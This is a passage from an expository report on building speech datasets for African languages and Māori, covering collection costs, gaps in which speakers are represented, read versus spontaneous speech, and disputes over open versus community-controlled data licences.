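Transcribing speech costs more than recording it because it takes much longer. Few speakers of Bambara, the Malian language in the project, can write it. Diarra and colleagues report that transcribers needed about 17 hours for each hour of speech, even though they were correcting a draft made by software. Google's WAXAL dataset has far more audio than its partners could transcribe. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) report in *WAXAL* that it contains more than 14,100 hours of spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, with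 transcripts for about 2,340 hours. Developers can still use the untranscribed audio for training methods that learn from sound alone.

The benefit of each extra hour of speech falls quickly. In *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) trained a speech recognition model on different amounts of data from the South African part of African Next Voices. In Xhosa, the word error rate fell from 39.6% with 50 hours to 26.1% with 150 and 24.2% with 250. At the Kenyan rates, each extra 100-hour batch would cost about $5,400 in pay, but the first removed seven times as many errors as the second. Some of these gains may come from longer training rather than the extra speech itself, because each model went through its data once, so those with more data trained for longer.

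Recordings also can't fix a badly designed tokeniser. Diack and colleagues fine-tuned three models on WAXAL's Amharic data. Two got 41% and 48% of words wrong, but the third, OpenAI's Whisper, still got 93% wrong, partly because its tokeniser split the three-byte Amharic characters. More than half of its transcripts contained broken characters.

A few hundred hours of speech can be enough to train a useful speech recogniser, but they contain little text for training a language model. At 100 words a minute and 6 bytes a word, an hour of speech yields 36 kilobytes. Collecting a gigabyte, the amount used to train a *Goldfish* model that could write a grammatical sentence, would take about 28,000 hours and cost about $1.5 million in pay for speakers and transcribers. Paying people to write would cost almost as much. The Kenyan team paid about 8 cents a sentence, and a gigabyte holds some 17 million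 ten-word sentences. Direct collection is affordable for speech recognition, fine-tuning and testing, but it can't replace found text for pretraining a model.

### Reaching people who are offline

In Mali, trained facilitators recorded 512 people in Bamako and in towns and villages up to 300 kilometres away. A speaker who works with a facilitator doesn't need a phone or an internet connection, and can answer spoken questions even if they can't read. Some contributors knew a great deal about farming, health or crafts. Since few people write Bambara, much of what these contributors said would probably never have appeared on the web.

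Kenya's contributors used the app themselves, which limited who could take part. It worked badly on older budget phones, used a lot of data and had trouble uploading recordings from rural areas. Some people also distrusted the project because it asked for identity and phone numbers in order to pay them. The results fell well short of the quotas:

| Group | Target | Share of contributors | Not recorded |
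|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 40.6% | 11.1% |
| People over 40 | About 45% | 5.2% | 39.5% |
| People with college or university education | None | 64.0% | 12.0% |

Only about 9% of contributors whose age the team recorded were over 40. Students and unemployed people made up just over half of all contributors, perhaps because they had the most time and $16 an hour was worth more to them. People with only primary schooling made up 2.6%.

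The other countries had similar gaps. Men and women were not equally represented in the Malian data, which Diarra and colleagues attribute to cultural and security constraints. The South African team recruited partly through digital campaigns and universities, and its isiNdebele recordings include nobody aged 50 or over.

Data collected directly from speakers can therefore have a coverage error much like that of web data. But project staff can ask contributors about themselves and use the answers to find the error and correct it in later recruitment. In Kenya, coordinators for Maasai and Somali earned 700 shillings, or about $5, for each person they recruited who completed an hour of approved speech. Paying coordinators more to recruit older speakers might be the cheapest way to improve the next version of the dataset.

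### Reading, describing and conversing

Read speech is the easiest to collect because the transcript already exists. But it excludes people who can't read the language, and it records the writer's words rather than the speaker's. Readers also pause less and rarely restart sentences or switch languages.

A model trained on read speech can fail on spontaneous speech. Marivate and colleagues trained one model on Swivuriso, which contains both, and another on NCHLT, an older corpus of read speech.

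| Training data | Word error rate on Swivuriso | Word error rate on NCHLT |
|---|---|---|
| Swivuriso | 24% | 29% |
| NCHLT | 71% | 14% |

The two datasets differ in subject matter and recording conditions as well as in their use of read speech. Within Swivuriso, a model trained on several languages made slightly more errors on read speech (18.2%) than on spontaneous speech (15.8%), partly because some of the sentences the team had taken from existing texts as prompts were in English. Speakers translated these into Zulu as they read, so the transcripts didn't match the recordings.

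Describing a picture is closer to everyday speech, but it differs from conversation because the speaker is alone, knows that someone will judge the recording and didn't choose the topic. The Kenyan team rejected recordings with more than one speaker, which removed interruptions and overlapping speech. The team also favoured dialects common in formal media, including the Dholuo used on Luo radio stations. In Mali, facilitators discouraged people from mixing in French, and the team limited the range of accents to simplify training.

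These choices can make a model worse at handling ordinary speech. RobotsMali, the laboratory behind the Bambara recordings, compared a model trained on them with one trained on everyday speech. The first had a lower word error rate on a varied test set (36.1% against 39.4%), but native speakers who reviewed the output judged that model slightly less robust on natural recordings. Developers who need a model to handle family arguments or busy phone-ins will have to record some, with the consent of everyone who speaks.

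### What volunteers, markets and grants have delivered

Mozilla's Common Voice relies on volunteers. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice*, speakers request a language, translate the website, collect sentences, read them aloud and check each other's recordings. Diack and colleagues put the total at more than 19,000 hours in 290 languages. The hours are very unevenly spread. Kinyarwanda has more than 1,183 approved hours, while one release had 9 hours for six South African languages combined, from 28 people. Using volunteers costs a project little money, but it favours languages whose speakers have spare time and someone to organise them.

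In November 2025 the Mozilla Foundation launched the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities can sell datasets or set conditions on their use. New Common Voice releases are now available only there, and users must create an account and accept its terms. Mozilla says communities can also choose from more licences than before. One dataset on the platform, NaijaVoices' *Everyday Interactions in Ibọnọ and Obolo Languages* (2025), contains 11.3 hours of everyday speech from 20 adults in two Nigerian languages and is free for non-commercial use. The Mozilla Foundation later reported that the platform had thousands of users, including large AI companies. This is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how much money has reached any community.

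LINGUA Africa is at an earlier stage. The Masakhane African Languages Hub runs the programme with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org. It offered grants of $50,000 to $250,000 and up to $400,000 in cloud computing credits, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026). Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that the programme chose 26 projects in August from more than 800 applications. Microsoft says they cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. Only some of the grants fund new data, and others fund models or practical applications. So far the programme has only named its grantees, and datasets may take years, as WAXAL's partners spent more than three years collecting theirs.

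Hugging Face and MLCommons, an industry consortium, released the Unsupervised People's Speech dataset in January 2025. It is far larger than African Next Voices, with more than a million hours of audio in at least 89 languages. But they took the audio from the Internet Archive instead of recording speakers, and most of it is in American English. The dataset also has no human transcripts, so it resembles a web crawl more than it does African Next Voices.

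### The dispute over open release

Under an open licence, a student in Nairobi and a company in California can both use a dataset without asking permission. Other researchers can check the data, correct it and combine it with their own. But the company has more computing power, staff and data, so it may release a product before local developers can. The speakers would have been paid once for recording, if at all, and would then pay to use the product.

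Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence in response. Tarkowski (2026) explains in *An experiment in equitable data licensing* that the licence's terms depend on where users are. People in Africa, and in any other country that the World Bank does not class as high-income, may use and adapt the data if they credit its source and share their adaptations on the same terms. Anyone else must first provide a benefit that the data's owners specify, such as money, computing time or training for local staff.

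Supporters of openness objected that the licence restricts access to a shared resource. Tarkowski disagrees but acknowledges practical problems. The licence doesn't define the benefit, and communities may struggle to find out whether a company has trained on their data, or to sue it if it has. The licence also gives Chinese companies the same generous terms as African ones, because China is not a high-income country. The Mozilla Foundation supported the licence's development and commissioned Tarkowski's report, so the report's criticisms are more credible than its praise.

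In April 2026 Tarkowski knew of one dataset under the licence, a collection of Dholuo speech called DhoNam. A Setswana dataset followed in May. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), written by the Setswana dataset's creators, says that commercial users have to approach them first. Tarkowski reads the licence differently and finds no general limit on commercial use in its text.

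A restriction also gives a community little bargaining power if similar data is free elsewhere. Wanzare led the work on DhoNam, but also worked with colleagues on a Kenyan dataset, published under CC BY, that includes 723 hours of Dholuo. A company that doesn't want to negotiate over DhoNam can use those recordings instead. Okorie likewise co-wrote Swivuriso, which criticises standard licences for neglecting community control but uses CC BY. According to Okorie, funders strongly influence how projects share their data and typically require open release.

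In *Open but Incompatible*, van Gassen (2026) reviewed more than twenty groups of African-language corpora and warned that some cannot legally be combined because their licences conflict. For example, one Creative Commons licence requires adaptations to keep the same terms and another forbids commercial use, so nobody can publish a merged dataset that satisfies both. This most harms languages with only two or three datasets. The terms of a single dataset can also be unclear. WAXAL was presented as CC BY, but van Gassen found that its own dataset page contradicted this.

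### Te Hiku Media's control of Māori recordings

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand's Far North, has kept its recordings and built its own models from them. In 2018 it ran a campaign to add to its archive. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up within ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech. Contributors keep ownership of their data, and the station's Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence forbids uses such as surveillance and discrimination, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. The station also turned down technology companies that wanted to buy its data, Futures Centre reports.

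The main benefit of this control may be that people who know the language decide when a model is good enough. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the word error rate of the station's speech recogniser fell from 27% to 10% as its training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. Native speakers in the region often pronounce "wh" as "h", and one new version, despite a better overall score, began to split *whakamua* ("forward") into the nonsensical *haka mua*.

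The language specialists refused to release that version. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused the fault and fixed it with about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori and more than 500 hours of artificial mixed-language speech. A company that looked only at the average error rate would probably have released the model.

The major models, which most people use, include Māori, although critics worry that restrictive licences keep languages out of them. Pam (2026), in *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values*, quotes a magazine report that ChatGPT writes fluent Māori in the standard form taught in schools. The station's refusal protected its archive, but companies had other sources and could still build Māori products. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of web audio, which members of Te Hiku's team criticised in Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), *OpenAI’s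 Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*.

The objection is stronger for a language with almost nothing online. If one archive holds most of the recorded speech in Dahalo, a developer who is refused access has no adequate alternative source. Even if the archive is willing to share, a company training on hundreds of languages may leave Dahalo out rather than negotiate. Clear published terms, with a fixed price or a named benefit, would reduce that risk without giving the data away.

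### Crawling, direct collection and federation compared

| | Crawling | Direct collection | Federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Public web pages that a crawler can find | Anyone a fieldworker can meet, including people who are offline | Private messages and unpublished archives, if they are digital |
| Balance | Favours whoever publishes most | Organisers can set quotas, but may miss them | Favours people with good phones and holders with a lot of data |
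| Cost | Very low per word, plus filtering | At least $54 per transcribed hour at Kenyan rates, plus fieldwork | Little for collection, but much for software, computers and permissions |
| Control | Site owners can block crawlers, but speakers have little say | Speakers can agree terms beforehand, but lose most control after open release | Holders keep the data, but can't easily remove what a model has learned |
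| Ease of audit | Anyone can read a sample | Anyone with access can compare recordings with transcripts | Usually only the holder can read the data |

Crawling is still the only affordable source of text for pretraining, and speakers can improve it by submitting web addresses, as they did for Common Crawl. Collecting data directly from speakers is better for mainly spoken languages, for groups missing from other data, and for all test sets. Data collected this way needs no special training method, and its mistakes are much easier to find.

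Federation is most useful when data holders could not release their material under any licence, as with the Hebrew clinical notes. Private messages are another example, because prompts cannot reproduce what people write to their families and few people would sell years of chats.

An archive that is willing to share its recordings on conditions can usually set those conditions in a contract. In 2024, RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, announced a collaboration involving Te Hiku that barred any reuse of the recordings beyond what the parties had agreed. It also provided for a check on how well the transcription tools handled dialect. Contracts depend on trust because the recipient holds a copy of the data, but they let someone listen to the data and correct it. Attribution-based control might one day offer similar control without giving the recipient a copy.

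Even a project that chooses federation can afford to record its own independent test set. At the Kenyan rates, recording an hour each from 400 rural speakers would cost about $22,000 in pay for speakers and transcribers, and a test set requires far less speech than that.
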